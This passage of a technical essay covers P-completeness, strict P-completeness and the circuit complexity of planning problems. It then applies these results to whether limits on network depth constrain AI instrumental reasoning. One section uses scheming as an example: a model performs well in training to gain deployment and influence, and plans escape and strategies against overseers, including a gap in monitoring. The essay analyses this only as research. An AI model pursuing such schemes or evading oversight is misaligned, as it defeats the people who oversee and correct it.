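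The wiring can even be the same for every problem. Greenlaw and colleagues point out that the machine in the proof can be a universal one, which reads a program and runs it. The program becomes part of the input, and only the size of the grid varies. Evaluating this regular grid is P-complete, so the difficulty does not come from deciphering an unfamiliar wiring diagram.

### Which circuits are hard to evaluate

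Researchers have identified which features of a circuit make it hard to evaluate by restricting the circuits allowed as input. Greenlaw and colleagues collect most of the results below. The last row comes from *An Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Formula Evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1992).

| Circuits allowed in the input | Difficulty of evaluating them |
|---|---|
| AND, OR and NOT gates, wired in any way | P-complete |
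| Monotone (no NOT gates) | P-complete |
| Planar (drawn on a page without crossing wires) | P-complete |
| Planar and monotone | In NC |
| Monotone, with each gate's result going to two places | P-complete |
| Formulas, with each gate's result going to one place | In NC1 |

Goldschlager proved the monotone case by replacing each wire with two, one for its value and one for the opposite. An AND gate becomes an AND gate for the values and an OR gate for the opposites, and an OR gate becomes the reverse. A NOT gate becomes a swap of the two wires. The new circuit also needs the opposite of every input bit, which the translator supplies.

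For planar circuits, Goldschlager replaced each crossing with a small circuit that swaps the two values without crossing any wires. Suppose wire x is on the left and wire y is on the right. The circuit first computes z = x ⊕ y, which is 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1. It then outputs x ⊕ z on the left, which equals y, and z ⊕ y on the right, which equals x.

These two constructions do not work together, because doubling the wires creates new crossings and the circuit that removes a crossing needs NOT gates. No planar monotone circuit can replace it. Planar monotone circuits can be evaluated in NC, and depth of order log² n is enough if all the inputs lie on one face of the drawing.

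The last two rows of the table differ only in how often a circuit can reuse each result. Spira's theorem gives a shallow circuit for any single formula, but in the formula evaluation problem the formula is part of the input, so the evaluating circuit also has to find where to cut it. Buss and colleagues showed that logarithmic depth is still enough and that the problem is complete for NC1. If each result can be used in two places, the problem is P-complete, even if the circuit is arranged in levels that each read only from the level before.

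The type of gate also matters. Evaluating a circuit made only of ⊕ and NOT gates is in NC2 however deep the circuit is, because a table of bits can describe the combined effect of many levels, as it did for the row of lamps.

### What P-completeness leaves open

A P-complete problem is inherently sequential only if P and NC differ. Part of the evidence that they differ is that attempts to prove them equal have failed. The known methods for reducing the depth of an arbitrary computation save little depth and require circuits of exponential size, while those that reach polylogarithmic depth at a feasible size work only for restricted kinds of machine.

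Greenlaw and colleagues also made an argument about memory: if P equalled NC, polylogarithmic memory would be enough to evaluate any circuit. A natural way to save memory is to store only a few gate values at a time and recompute the others when needed. For some circuits with n gates, this method has to store on the order of n/log n values at once. They noted that essentially all known circuit evaluation algorithms worked this way.

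That argument has since weakened. Algorithms known since 2025 can evaluate a circuit with n gates in about √n bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors, far less than the n/log n bound allows. The bound does not apply to them because they can store combinations of several values in the same memory. They still need far more than polylogarithmic memory, but they show that a limit on one natural method need not apply to all methods.

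P-completeness also concerns the worst case. Linear programming, which maximizes a quantity subject to linear constraints, is P-complete in general but in NC when each constraint involves at most two variables. Finding an approximate answer can also be easier than finding an exact one. An example is finding the largest k for which a network contains a group whose members are each linked to at least k others in the group. For any fraction below one half, an NC algorithm can find a value that is at least that fraction of k, but the same task is P-complete for any fraction above one half.

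Some P-completeness proofs apply only to reproducing the output of a particular procedure. Suppose someone goes through a numbered list of people and adds each person to a committee unless they dislike somebody already on it. Deciding whether a given person gets in is P-complete. Yet an NC algorithm can find a committee whose members all get along and to which nobody else can be added, though it may not be the one this procedure would choose. Reproducing the choices of Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting, a standard way of solving linear equations, is also P-complete, although other methods solve the equations in NC. A proof about a planning procedure would have the same limitation if another procedure could find an equally good plan.

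Even if P and NC differ, P-completeness rules out only polylogarithmic depth. A P-complete problem can still have circuits whose depth is a small power of the input length. For example, the circuit value problem remains P-complete if every circuit description of length s must be followed by s² meaningless zeros, because a logarithmic-space translator can add the zeros. The input length N is then about s², so a circuit that evaluates the gates one level at a time has depth of about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. With s⁹⁹ zeros, the depth would be about N^(1/99).

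A P-complete planning problem with horizon T could therefore still have circuits of depth √T. In practice, that could be better than membership in NC, which guarantees only polylogarithmic depth. With base-2 logarithms, √n is less than log³ n until n reaches about 620 million, and less than log⁴ n until about 13 trillion, according to Greenlaw and colleagues.

### Strict P-completeness

In the early 1990s, Anne Condon introduced strict P-completeness to find out how much speedup P-complete problems allow. A parallel algorithm has polynomial speedup if it uses polynomially many processors and is faster than the sequential algorithm by a factor of at least n^ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Reducing t steps to √t counts as polynomial speedup, but reducing them to t/log n does not.

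Condon's main example is evaluating square circuits, which have as many gates in each level as they have levels. A square circuit with n gates has √n levels, so a parallel algorithm that evaluates one level at a time takes about √n rounds. (This and later figures ignore logarithmic factors.) Condon proved that any sequential computation of t steps can be turned into a square circuit with about t levels, and therefore about t² gates.

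Suppose someone found a way to evaluate square circuits in n^0.4 rounds. A computation of t steps would take (t²)^0.4 = t^0.8 rounds, so a million steps would take about 63,000 rounds. The conversion works for every problem in P, so every such problem would have a polynomial speedup. If even one problem in P has no polynomial speedup, nobody can lower the exponent for square circuits below ½.

The general definition, as Greenlaw and colleagues state it, has two parts. A problem is strict D(n)-P-complete if

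- it has a parallel algorithm that takes time D(n), up to logarithmic factors; and
- for every problem in P, every sequential running time t(n) for it that is at least linear and eventually never decreases, and every ε > 0, there is an NC reduction f to the first problem such that D(|f(x)|) = O(t(|x|) · |x|^ε), where |x| is the length of x.

The second condition means that translating an input and then running the parallel algorithm takes hardly any longer than solving the original problem sequentially. The reduction also must not shrink its input too much. For square circuits, D(n) = √n and the translated input has length about t², so D of that length is about t.

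The definition depends on how much a reduction lengthens its input, which ordinary P-completeness ignores. If a problem has a sequential algorithm that takes n² steps and the reduction produces an input of length n⁴, then D(n) can be at most √n. Reductions that lengthen the input more therefore give weaker bounds. For example, a clique is a set of points that are all linked to each other, and one problem is to find the maximal clique that comes first in a fixed ordering. The parallel algorithm for this problem takes about √n rounds, but the known reduction establishes a threshold of only n^(1/4).

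In 1995, Greenlaw and colleagues knew of only one strict P-complete problem besides the one on square circuits, a planning problem for finite-horizon Markov decision processes. Its threshold is n^(1/3) when the horizon is proportional to the number of states.

For these two problems, strict P-completeness raises the lower bound on depth from "more than polylogarithmic" to close to the depth of the obvious method. This bound relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NC, namely that some problem in P has no polynomial speedup, and it doesn't rule out improvements smaller than a power of n.

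A strict P-complete problem may already have a large parallel speedup. For example, evaluating a square circuit takes about n steps sequentially but √n rounds in parallel. *Strict Sequential P-completeness* (1997) therefore proposed a more demanding definition, under which any polynomial speedup of the problem's best known sequential algorithm would imply a polynomial speedup for all of P.

### Whether P equals NC

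P versus NC appears to be open as of early December 2026. OpenAI's index of its October results lists no separation of the two classes, and Fortnow's and Aaronson's November and December posts about VP ≠ VNP and P versus NP report no proof either way on P versus NC. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the question, because P could still equal NC. NC is known to differ from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, but no one has ruled out that it equals P or even NP.

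In October, OpenAI proved that L = BPL. BPL contains the problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve using random bits with a small chance of error, and the theorem shows that such a machine can solve them without the random bits. Both classes were already known to lie inside NC2, so the result does not affect the problems in P that are not known to be in NC2. By contrast, a proof that L = P would put all of P in NC2. Computational Complexity noted in October that none of OpenAI's results brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved.

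VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Anthropic proved that algebraic circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which is more than any polynomial. This excludes the permanent from VP, the class of polynomials of moderate degree that have small algebraic circuits. The 1983 conversion can flatten all of these circuits to depth O(log² n). The theorem therefore separates functions that have small circuits from functions that don't, but it does not identify a function whose small circuits are all deep, as a proof of P ≠ NC would have to.

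Algebraic circuits may also be much weaker than Boolean ones. Computational Complexity compares how hard it is to test whether each kind of circuit always outputs zero. A fast randomized algorithm can check whether a VP circuit computes the zero polynomial, but checking whether any input makes a Boolean circuit output 1 is NP-complete, even for depth-2 circuits of AND and OR gates.

### How far to trust an unproved assumption

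Many researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, much like P ≠ NC, to show that a long list of problems was probably hard. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved the hypothesis false. On 28 November, John D. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that there was now a simpler proof.

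Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Even with 2⁶⁴ variables, it is 0.75n, ignoring the constant.

Two similar assumptions were also disproved, though only by small margins. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could improve on the exponent 2. Anthropic also reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. OpenAI proved another assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture.

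Experts had not expected this. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be fully confident in the strongest assumptions, such as a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Both the stronger version and the original were disproved ten years later.

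One reason to trust P ≠ NC more than the three assumptions that failed is that refuting it would have broader consequences. Bill Gasarch draws this distinction between P ≠ NP and the failed assumptions in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), using a draft from two years earlier. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but there was no comparable theorem for the three assumptions. P ≠ NC resembles P ≠ NP in this respect because, by Ladner's theorem, shallow circuits for evaluating circuits would give shallow circuits for every problem in P.

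This is a reason for confidence but not a proof. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP itself fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

Refuting P ≠ NC would also have different consequences from refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The results that followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support but could still be true, as Computational Complexity points out. If P equalled NC, every P-complete problem would be in NC, so every claim that such a problem is inherently sequential would be false.

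The assumption behind strict P-completeness, that some problem in P has no polynomial speedup, is easier to refute than P ≠ NC. Refuting P ≠ NC by way of square circuits would require reducing the time for evaluating them from √n to a power of log n, while n^0.4995 would be enough to refute the strict P-completeness assumption. This improvement of 0.0005 in the exponent would be the same as Anthropic's for shortest paths, but it would speed up every problem in P.

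## Which planning problems are inherently sequential

The argument for a depth limit on planning assumes that reasoning over T steps requires solving T dependent steps. For some planning problems, only the usual algorithm needs these dependent steps, and a shallow circuit can find the same plan. Other planning problems are P-complete. The difference depends mostly on whether the planner controls everything that happens on the way to the goal, and on whether the input lists the states or describes them by variables.

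### When every action has one certain result

In an explicit planning problem with deterministic actions, finding a plan means finding a path through a graph whose nodes are states and directed edges are actions. This problem, graph reachability, is NL-complete, a result that Greenlaw and colleagues credit to Savitch. Repeated squaring solves it in circuit depth of order log² n, even if the shortest plan passes through every state.

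Rewards do not change this. Let W_t(i, j) be the largest total reward that a planner can collect on a journey of t steps from state i to state j. Then

W_2t(i, j) = max over k of [W_t(i, k) + W_t(k, j)].

This is repeated squaring with addition in place of AND and a maximum in place of OR. Shallow circuits can do both operations, and about log₂ T rounds cover T steps.

Both methods work because the planner can choose a halfway state k in advance, so a circuit can check both halves of the plan at the same time.

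### When somebody else also moves

Suppose another agent chooses what happens next in some states, and the plan has to work whatever that agent does. The states where the planner chooses are OR states, because the planner can guarantee reaching the goal if it can do so from at least one next state. The states where the other agent chooses are AND states, because the planner must be able to guarantee reaching the goal from every next state. Deciding whether the planner can guarantee reaching the goal from the start is AND/OR reachability, which is P-complete.

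The proof turns a monotone circuit into a planning problem. Each OR gate becomes an OR state, each AND gate becomes an AND state, and the inputs of a gate become the states that can follow it. An input bit of 1 leads to the goal and an input bit of 0 leads to a dead end. The planner starts at the output gate.

For example, take a circuit with the input bits x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 and these four gates:

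- g₁ = x₁ OR x₂
- g₂ = g₁ AND x₂
- g₃ = g₁ AND x₃
- g₄ = g₂ OR g₃, the output

Evaluating the gates in order gives g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 1.

The planning problem has nine states: the four gates, the three input bits, the goal and the dead end. A planner can solve it backwards by collecting the states from which reaching the goal is guaranteed. In each round, the planner adds an OR state to this winning set if at least one of that state's next states is already in it, and an AND state if all of them are.

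| State | Who chooses | Next states | Value in the circuit | Joins the winning set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Nobody (one way on) | Goal | 1 | Round 1 |
| x₂ | Nobody (one way on) | Dead end | 0 | Never |
| x₃ | Nobody (one way on) | Goal | 1 | Round 1 |
| g₁ | Planner | x₁ or x₂ | 1 | Round 2 |
| g₂ | Other agent | g₁ or x₂ | 0 | Never |
| g₃ | Other agent | g₁ or x₃ | 1 | Round 3 |
| g₄ (start) | Planner | g₂ or g₃ | 1 | Round 4 |

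The start joins the winning set, so a plan exists. The planner moves to g₃, and if the other agent then moves to g₁, the planner moves to x₁. The states in the winning set are exactly the gates and inputs with value 1. If x₃ were 0, it would lead to the dead end. The other agent could then respond to a move to g₃ by going to x₃, and to a move to g₂ by going to x₂, so the planner would have no guaranteed plan and the circuit would output 0.

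Translating a monotone circuit into an AND/OR reachability problem only relabels the wiring, so it can be done with memory logarithmic in the circuit's size. Evaluating monotone circuits is P-complete, so AND/OR reachability is at least as hard as every problem in P. AND/OR reachability is also in P, because every round except the last adds a state to the winning set, so the number of rounds is at most the number of states plus one.

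Repeated squaring fails on this problem because the other agent's moves also affect where the planner will be after T/2 steps, so the planner cannot pick a single halfway state. It can only aim for a set of states, and it needs the set from which the second half of the plan succeeds. A circuit would have to work out the second half before starting on the first, or else try every possible set. There are about four billion possible sets for 32 states, and 2^1000 for 1,000 states.

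Several games show the same effect. In one that Chandra and Stockmeyer studied, a cat and a mouse take turns moving along the arrows of a graph, and the mouse wins if it reaches a particular point without being caught. Deciding whether the mouse has a winning strategy is P-complete. But if the cat follows a fixed rule that the mouse knows, the two positions can be treated as a single state, and only the mouse has a choice about which state comes next. A graph with N points gives at most 2N² such states, counting whose turn it is, and the mouse's problem becomes reachability. A shallow circuit can therefore solve the problem when the cat is predictable, though the circuit has to be much larger than one for a mouse alone.

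The length of a game also matters. Chandra and Tompa analysed two games in which a pair of players take turns sliding a token across a grid, one along rows and the other along columns, and discarding the part of the board on one side of the token. In Longcake the players discard the smaller part, so a game can last for many moves, and deciding who wins is P-complete. In Shortcake they discard the larger part, which cuts the board roughly in half each move, so a game on a 1,000 × 1,000 board ends after about 20 moves. Deciding who wins Shortcake is complete for AC1, a class inside NC2 that contains the problems with polynomial-size circuits of unbounded fan-in and depth of order log n.

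Reasoning about another agent can be P-complete even if each agent acts only once. Suppose one player chooses a row of a payoff table and the other chooses a column. A player can cross out a choice if another is at least as good whatever the opponent does. This may let the opponent cross out a choice, which may let the first player cross out another, and so on. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether a given row gets crossed out is P-complete, even in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The order of crossing out does not affect the answer, so the difficulty does not come from following a particular order.

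### When chance decides

In a Markov decision process, where actions have random outcomes, let V_t(s) be the largest expected reward from state s with t steps left, and let V_0(s) = 0. Then

V_t(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_(t−1)(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum covers all states s′. Computing V_1, V_2 and so on up to V_T solves the problem in polynomial time, in T dependent rounds.

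Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy is P-complete. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Their result holds for a finite horizon, an infinite horizon in which later rewards count for less, and an infinite horizon judged by average cost. They also proved that all three problems have very fast parallel algorithms if every action has only one possible result.

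Suppose that, in the four-gate circuit, a fair coin replaces the other agent and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. From g₁ the planner reaches the goal with probability 1. From g₂ the probability is ½, because the coin may send the planner to x₂. From g₃ it is 1, so from g₄ it is also 1. If x₃ were 0, the probabilities from g₃ and g₄ would both fall to ½. In general, the best probability is 1 if the circuit outputs 1 and less than 1 if it outputs 0, so computing the exact optimum solves the circuit value problem.

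The margin can be tiny. If a path through the circuit passes through k AND gates, a bad outcome may need k unlucky coin tosses in a row, so the best probability of success may be 1 − 2^(−k). This version of the proof therefore does not show how hard it is to approximate the optimum.

Random outcomes alone do not make planning sequential. If the policy is fixed, a table of probabilities describes each step, and a circuit can compute the expected reward over T steps by squaring this table about log₂ T times. If the planner chooses actions whose outcomes are certain, the formula for W applies again. When the planner chooses actions and their outcomes are random, it has to compare averages that depend on later choices in every branch. With two actions in each of ten states, there are 1,024 possible rules for a single step and about a million pairs of rules for two steps, and no known small table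 summarizes them all.

There is also evidence that the depth for these processes grows roughly in proportion to T. When the horizon is proportional to the number of states, Condon's result on strict P-completeness gives a threshold of n^(1/3) parallel rounds, where n is the input length. An input that lists N actions for each of N states, with a probability for every possible next state, has about N³ entries, so the threshold is about N, and therefore about T. A parallel algorithm that needed only T^0.9 rounds for such inputs would speed up every problem in P by a power of its input length.

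The difficulty of planning in a finite-horizon Markov decision process depends heavily on how the input represents the process and what kind of policy is allowed. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) found versions complete for classes from NL up to exponential space. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the planner cannot fully observe the state. Even with full observation, it becomes complete for exponential time if the horizon T is written in binary, because a 50-digit T can then require 10¹⁵ steps.

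### When variables describe the states

The standard model of succinct planning is named after STRIPS, a planner Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. In its simplest form, a state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which specify which facts must be true and which must be false before it, and effects, which make facts true or false. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of actions makes all the goal facts hold.

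Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. It is PSPACE-hard because a planning problem can simulate any machine with polynomial memory, using one action for each combination of a machine rule and a memory cell. It stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions, both positive, and two effects.

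Bylander used a recursive search to show that polynomial memory is enough. To decide whether a plan of at most L steps leads from one state to another, the algorithm tries every possible halfway state and checks the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory. With 50 facts, a plan may have about 10¹⁵ steps, but the recursion is only 50 levels deep. The algorithm stores a few states of 50 bits at each level, so it needs only a few thousand bits. However, it can be extremely slow, since it may have to make about 2^2,550 checks.

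A circuit can do the same search in parallel by squaring a table of all 2⁵⁰ states. This takes only about 2,550 levels but more than 10⁴⁶ AND gates, so the amount of work, rather than the depth, makes the problem infeasible.

No uniform NC circuits can decide STRIPS planning in general, and this holds unconditionally because NC is known to differ from PSPACE. This does not make STRIPS planning inherently sequential, because that term applies to problems in P, and STRIPS planning is in P only if P equals PSPACE. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about problems outside P, where they expect the main obstacle to be exponential rather than serial computation.

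Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, showed that the difficulty usually rises by another level if actions contain variables, as in "move block X onto block Y". Deciding whether a plan exists is then complete for exponential space, and it is still complete for exponential time if no action deletes a fact or requires one to be false. Both problems are provably outside P, so again the total work is infeasible at any depth.

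### When actions never undo anything

The difficulty falls sharply if actions can only make facts true. Each action in a shortest plan must then make at least one new fact true, so the plan has at most as many actions as there are facts. Bylander showed that the problem is still NP-complete if actions can require facts to be false. For example, painting the stairs achieves one goal but may block another that requires dry stairs, so the planner has to work out which facts to leave false and for how long.

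If all preconditions are positive as well, no action can prevent another from being applied. A planner can then use forward chaining, which starts with the initial facts, applies every action whose preconditions hold, and repeats until no new facts appear. This takes polynomial time, and the order of actions within a round does not matter.

Forward chaining is nevertheless P-complete, as the four-gate circuit illustrates. Each gate and each input bit becomes a fact, and x₁ and x₃ start out true. An AND gate becomes one action with two preconditions, such as "if g₁ and x₃ are true, make g₃ true". An OR gate becomes two actions with one precondition each, such as "if x₁ is true, make g₁ true" and "if x₂ is true, make g₁ true". With the resulting six actions, forward chaining adds g₁ in the first round, g₃ in the second and g₄ in the third, and never adds g₂. The same translation works for every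 monotone circuit. There is also an unconditional lower bound on the depth that circuits without NOT gates need to compute forward chaining.

If every action also has at most one precondition, the problem becomes NL-complete, according to Erol and colleagues. A planner can search backwards from a goal, replacing each subgoal with the precondition of an action that achieves it, so the number of subgoals never increases. The clerk's plan for opening the safe has this form because each of its five steps needs at most one earlier result and no step undoes another. The problem is then to find a path between facts, which would still be in NC2 if the chain had 500 such steps.

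Finding the shortest plan can be much harder than deciding whether one exists. Bylander proved that deciding whether there is a plan of at most T actions is NP-complete, even if every action has one positive precondition and one positive effect. One action may help with several goals, as when a single key opens several doors, and the planner has to find the smallest set of actions that achieves them all.

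| Planning problem | Complexity | Consequence for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, certain results | NL-complete | Order log² n is enough for any T |
| Explicit, random results, fixed policy | In NC for polynomial T | Polylogarithmic depth is enough |
| Explicit, random results, choice of actions | P-complete for polynomial T | More than polylogarithmic, unless P = NC |
| Explicit, with an opponent | P-complete | More than polylogarithmic, unless P = NC |
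| Shortcake (about 2 log₂ n moves) | AC1-complete | Order log² n is enough |
| STRIPS, no restrictions | PSPACE-complete | Not in NC, and probably infeasible at any depth |
| STRIPS, facts never undone | NP-complete | Probably infeasible at any depth |
| The same, positive preconditions only | P-complete | More than polylogarithmic, unless P = NC |
| The same, one precondition per action | NL-complete | Order log² n is enough |

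### What makes the difference

A long chain of means to an end does not by itself rule out parallel search. The Towers of Hanoi is an extreme case. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before moving any disc for the first time, the player must move all the smaller ones. With 50 discs, the shortest plan has 2⁵⁰ − 1 moves. Yet the disc to move depends only on how many zeros the move's number ends with in binary. Move 44 is 101100, with two final zeros, so it moves the third smallest disc. A shallow circuit can find the disc for any move without computing the earlier moves. Writing out the whole plan takes exponential time only because the plan is exponentially long.

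Bylander notes that a planner for stacking blocks can always take every stack apart and then build the required stacks from the table up. With 500 blocks this may take close to 1,000 moves, but each block's place in the order depends only on its height, which a circuit can compute in about nine rounds of doubling.

The P-complete problems share three features. They mix choices, where one good option is enough, with requirements, where several things must all succeed. They allow long alternations between the two. They also let many later steps depend on the same intermediate result. Removing any of these features can make the problem parallelizable. With only choices, AND/OR reachability becomes ordinary reachability. With about log n alternations, it is in AC1. If no result is used twice, it becomes formula evaluation, which is in NC1.

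The number of alternations therefore matters more than the number of actions. Suppose a planner faces 1,000 states and can take up to 1,024 actions between another agent's responses. The circuit squares a table of the planner's own moves ten times, which takes 110 levels and has to be done only once for the whole plan. Each exchange then adds 22 levels, 11 to check all of the other agent's responses and 11 to find the best position to aim for. A plan with five exchanges and more than 5,000 actions needs about 220 levels. A plan with 1,000 exchanges needs about 22,000 by this method, and nobody knows how to reduce that to a polylogarithmic number with a circuit of feasible size.

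### Which kind instrumental reasoning resembles

Instrumental reasoning means choosing something because it helps to achieve something else. Its simplest form is a chain of single prerequisites, like the clerk's route from the porter's lodge to the safe. Carlsmith's account of scheming rests on such a chain, in which performing well in training leads to deployment, deployment leads to influence, and influence serves the model's goal. If that were the whole problem, the length of the chain would not be an obstacle for a shallow circuit.

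Instrumental reasoning is more like forward chaining when a goal requires combining several means. An escape might require access to a machine, knowledge of a password and a gap in monitoring, each with several prerequisites. Such a problem can be P-complete, but only if the combinations are deeply nested and share results. A few conditions joined by "and" add only a few levels to the circuit.

Planning around another agent's responses looks most like a P-complete problem. The depth it needs depends on how predictable the other agent is. An overseer who follows a known routine is like the cat with a fixed rule, and the planner can treat the overseer as part of the state. If the overseer may respond in any way, the problem becomes AND/OR reachability, and each further round of "if they do this, I do that" adds depth to the known circuits. The argument for a depth limit would therefore apply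 best to long contests with an unpredictable opponent, and much less well to the idea that performing well in training helps achieve a distant goal.

A realistic planner would also have to work in a world described by variables rather than a list of states. Exact planning in such a world is infeasible in the worst case, however many layers the planner has. Any planner that works in practice must use approximations or special features of the problem, and the theorems about general planning do not establish how much depth those need.

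### The claim that sequential decision-making is inherently serial

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) support their hypothesis about decision-making with a theorem about one family of problems. The theorem assumes that P and NC differ.

The theorem concerns monotone circuits in which AND gates feed only OR gates and OR gates feed only AND gates. The "depth of ones" of such a circuit on a given input is the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1. Kirousis and Spirakis had proved that computing this number is P-hard, even to within any fixed factor.

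Liu and colleagues turn this into a deterministic decision problem. An agent sees a circuit with its input, alongside a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. It first selects a gate from one of the two, and the other disappears. It may then select one more gate at each step. At the end, it receives a reward equal to the depth of the deepest gate it selected, or nothing if any selected gate outputs 0.

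The agent's first choice shows whether the circuit's depth of ones is greater than the chain's length. Suppose the circuit has 100 gates and its deepest gate with value 1 is at depth 20. An optimal agent will prefer the circuit to chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and will prefer chains of length 32, 64 and 128 to the circuit. Running all eight comparisons in parallel therefore shows that the depth of ones is between 16 and 32. A policy that always earned at least some fixed fraction of the best reward would give a cruder estimate, but it would still be within a fixed factor of the true depth. So if P and NC differ, every policy that a uniform NC circuit can compute does arbitrarily badly in some of these environments. Unlike the coin-tossing proof, this one covers approximately optimal decisions.

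However, the decision is hard because working out the reward requires evaluating a circuit, and the theorem does not connect this difficulty to the number of steps. The reward depends only on the deepest selected gate, so an optimal plan can consist of a single action, selecting the deepest gate with output 1.

The theorem is also consistent with the result that planning with deterministic actions is in NC when the input lists every state. In this environment, a state is a set of selected gates, so a circuit of 100 gates has up to 2^100 states, and the input describes them instead of listing them.

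The paper also argues, less formally, that finding a good policy is inherently serial. Methods that improve a policy by trial need unbiased estimates of its reward, and the paper considers it unlikely that the state after i steps in a realistic environment can be found in fewer than about i sequential computing steps. But matrix squaring can do this for a fixed policy over an explicit list of states. The argument is therefore convincing only when there are too many states to list and the rules have no structure that lets a circuit combine many steps into a short description.

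Their experimental evidence comes from other groups. In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more positions before each move, but a larger search adds total work as well as serial work. A comparison of networks that control a simulated humanoid separates the two effects better. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, although it had far fewer weights. This suggests that depth helped more than width on that task. It does not show that the task requires depth, since the wider network may have failed to learn a solution it could represent.

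Liu and colleagues name several ways around their theorem. A policy may be allowed to run serially, or its users may tolerate rare disasters. A slow learning process might also find a good policy and compress it into a fast one. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns uniform circuits. But the compressed policy could be a shallow circuit of feasible size that handles every environment in the family only if every problem in P has non-uniform circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. It could be shallow if it had to handle only one environment or a limited range of them.

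## How plan length trades against size in circuits of fixed depth

When actions are deterministic and the input lists every state, planning is in NC2, but repeated squaring with unbounded fan-in still needs two more levels each time the horizon doubles. A circuit of fixed depth can't add levels, so it can only handle a longer horizon by using more gates. For circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, researchers have proved how quickly the number of gates must grow. These results are unconditional, unlike those about P-complete problems.

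### Fewer levels, more waypoints

Suppose a problem has N = 1,000 states and one goal state, and we want to know whether a plan of at most T = 64 steps reaches the goal. A two-level circuit can check every route. Each AND gate checks the 64 steps of one route, and an OR gate combines the results. A route is a choice of 63 states between the start and the goal, so the circuit has 1,000⁶³ = 10¹⁸⁹ AND gates. "Do nothing" counts as an action, so the circuit also finds shorter plans.

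With four levels, the circuit can work in two rounds. The first round checks, for every pair of states, whether some eight-step journey leads from one to the other, by trying all 1,000⁷ choices of seven waypoints. There are a million pairs, so this takes 10²⁷ AND gates. The second round treats each of these journeys as a single step and checks whether eight of them in a row lead from the start to the goal, which adds only 10²¹ gates.

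In general, r rounds take 2r levels. Each round joins T^(1/r) legs and needs about N^(T^(1/r) + 1) AND gates. Setting d = 2r gives circuits of depth d and size N^O(T^(2/d)). Chen, Oliveira and colleagues describe this construction as folklore in *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity* (2015). Repeated squaring is the case with two legs per round.

The table gives the sizes for plans of 64 and 729 steps, two horizons that divide evenly into rounds.

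| Levels | Legs per round, T = 64 | AND gates, T = 64 | Legs per round, T = 729 | AND gates, T = 729 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 10¹⁸⁹ | 729 | 10²¹⁸⁴ |
| 4 | 8 | 10²⁷ | 27 | 10⁸⁴ |
| 6 | 4 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 9 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 12 | 2 | 5 × 10⁹ | 3 | 5 × 10¹² |

The first few extra levels reduce the number of gates the most. For 64 steps, going from two levels to four divides the number of gates by 10¹⁶², while going from six to twelve divides it by about 400,000. Even the step-by-step method, with 128 levels, uses 64 million AND gates. The longer horizon multiplies the number of gates by 1,000 at twelve levels and by 10⁵⁷ at four.

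*Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* uses waypoints outside planning, to compute a function from finite-field arithmetic. Each stage of the calculation needs only a few bits of state, so a circuit with nine levels can try all the intermediate states using 2^O(√n log n) gates for n input bits.

### How many gates a shallow circuit must have

Chen and colleagues proved that the waypoint method is close to the best possible. For every d and every T up to N^(1/5), every depth-d circuit that decides whether there is a plan of at most T steps has size at least N^(c·T^(1/d)/d), where c > 0 is a constant. For larger T, up to N, they proved a weaker bound with T^(1/(5d)) in place of T^(1/d). Both bounds hold even if every action has another action that undoes it, because the theorem is about undirected graphs.

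The theorem describes how circuit size grows, so it cannot be used to check individual entries in the table. The proof does not give a value for c, and T = 64 is below N^(1/5) only if there are more than 64⁵ (about a billion) states.

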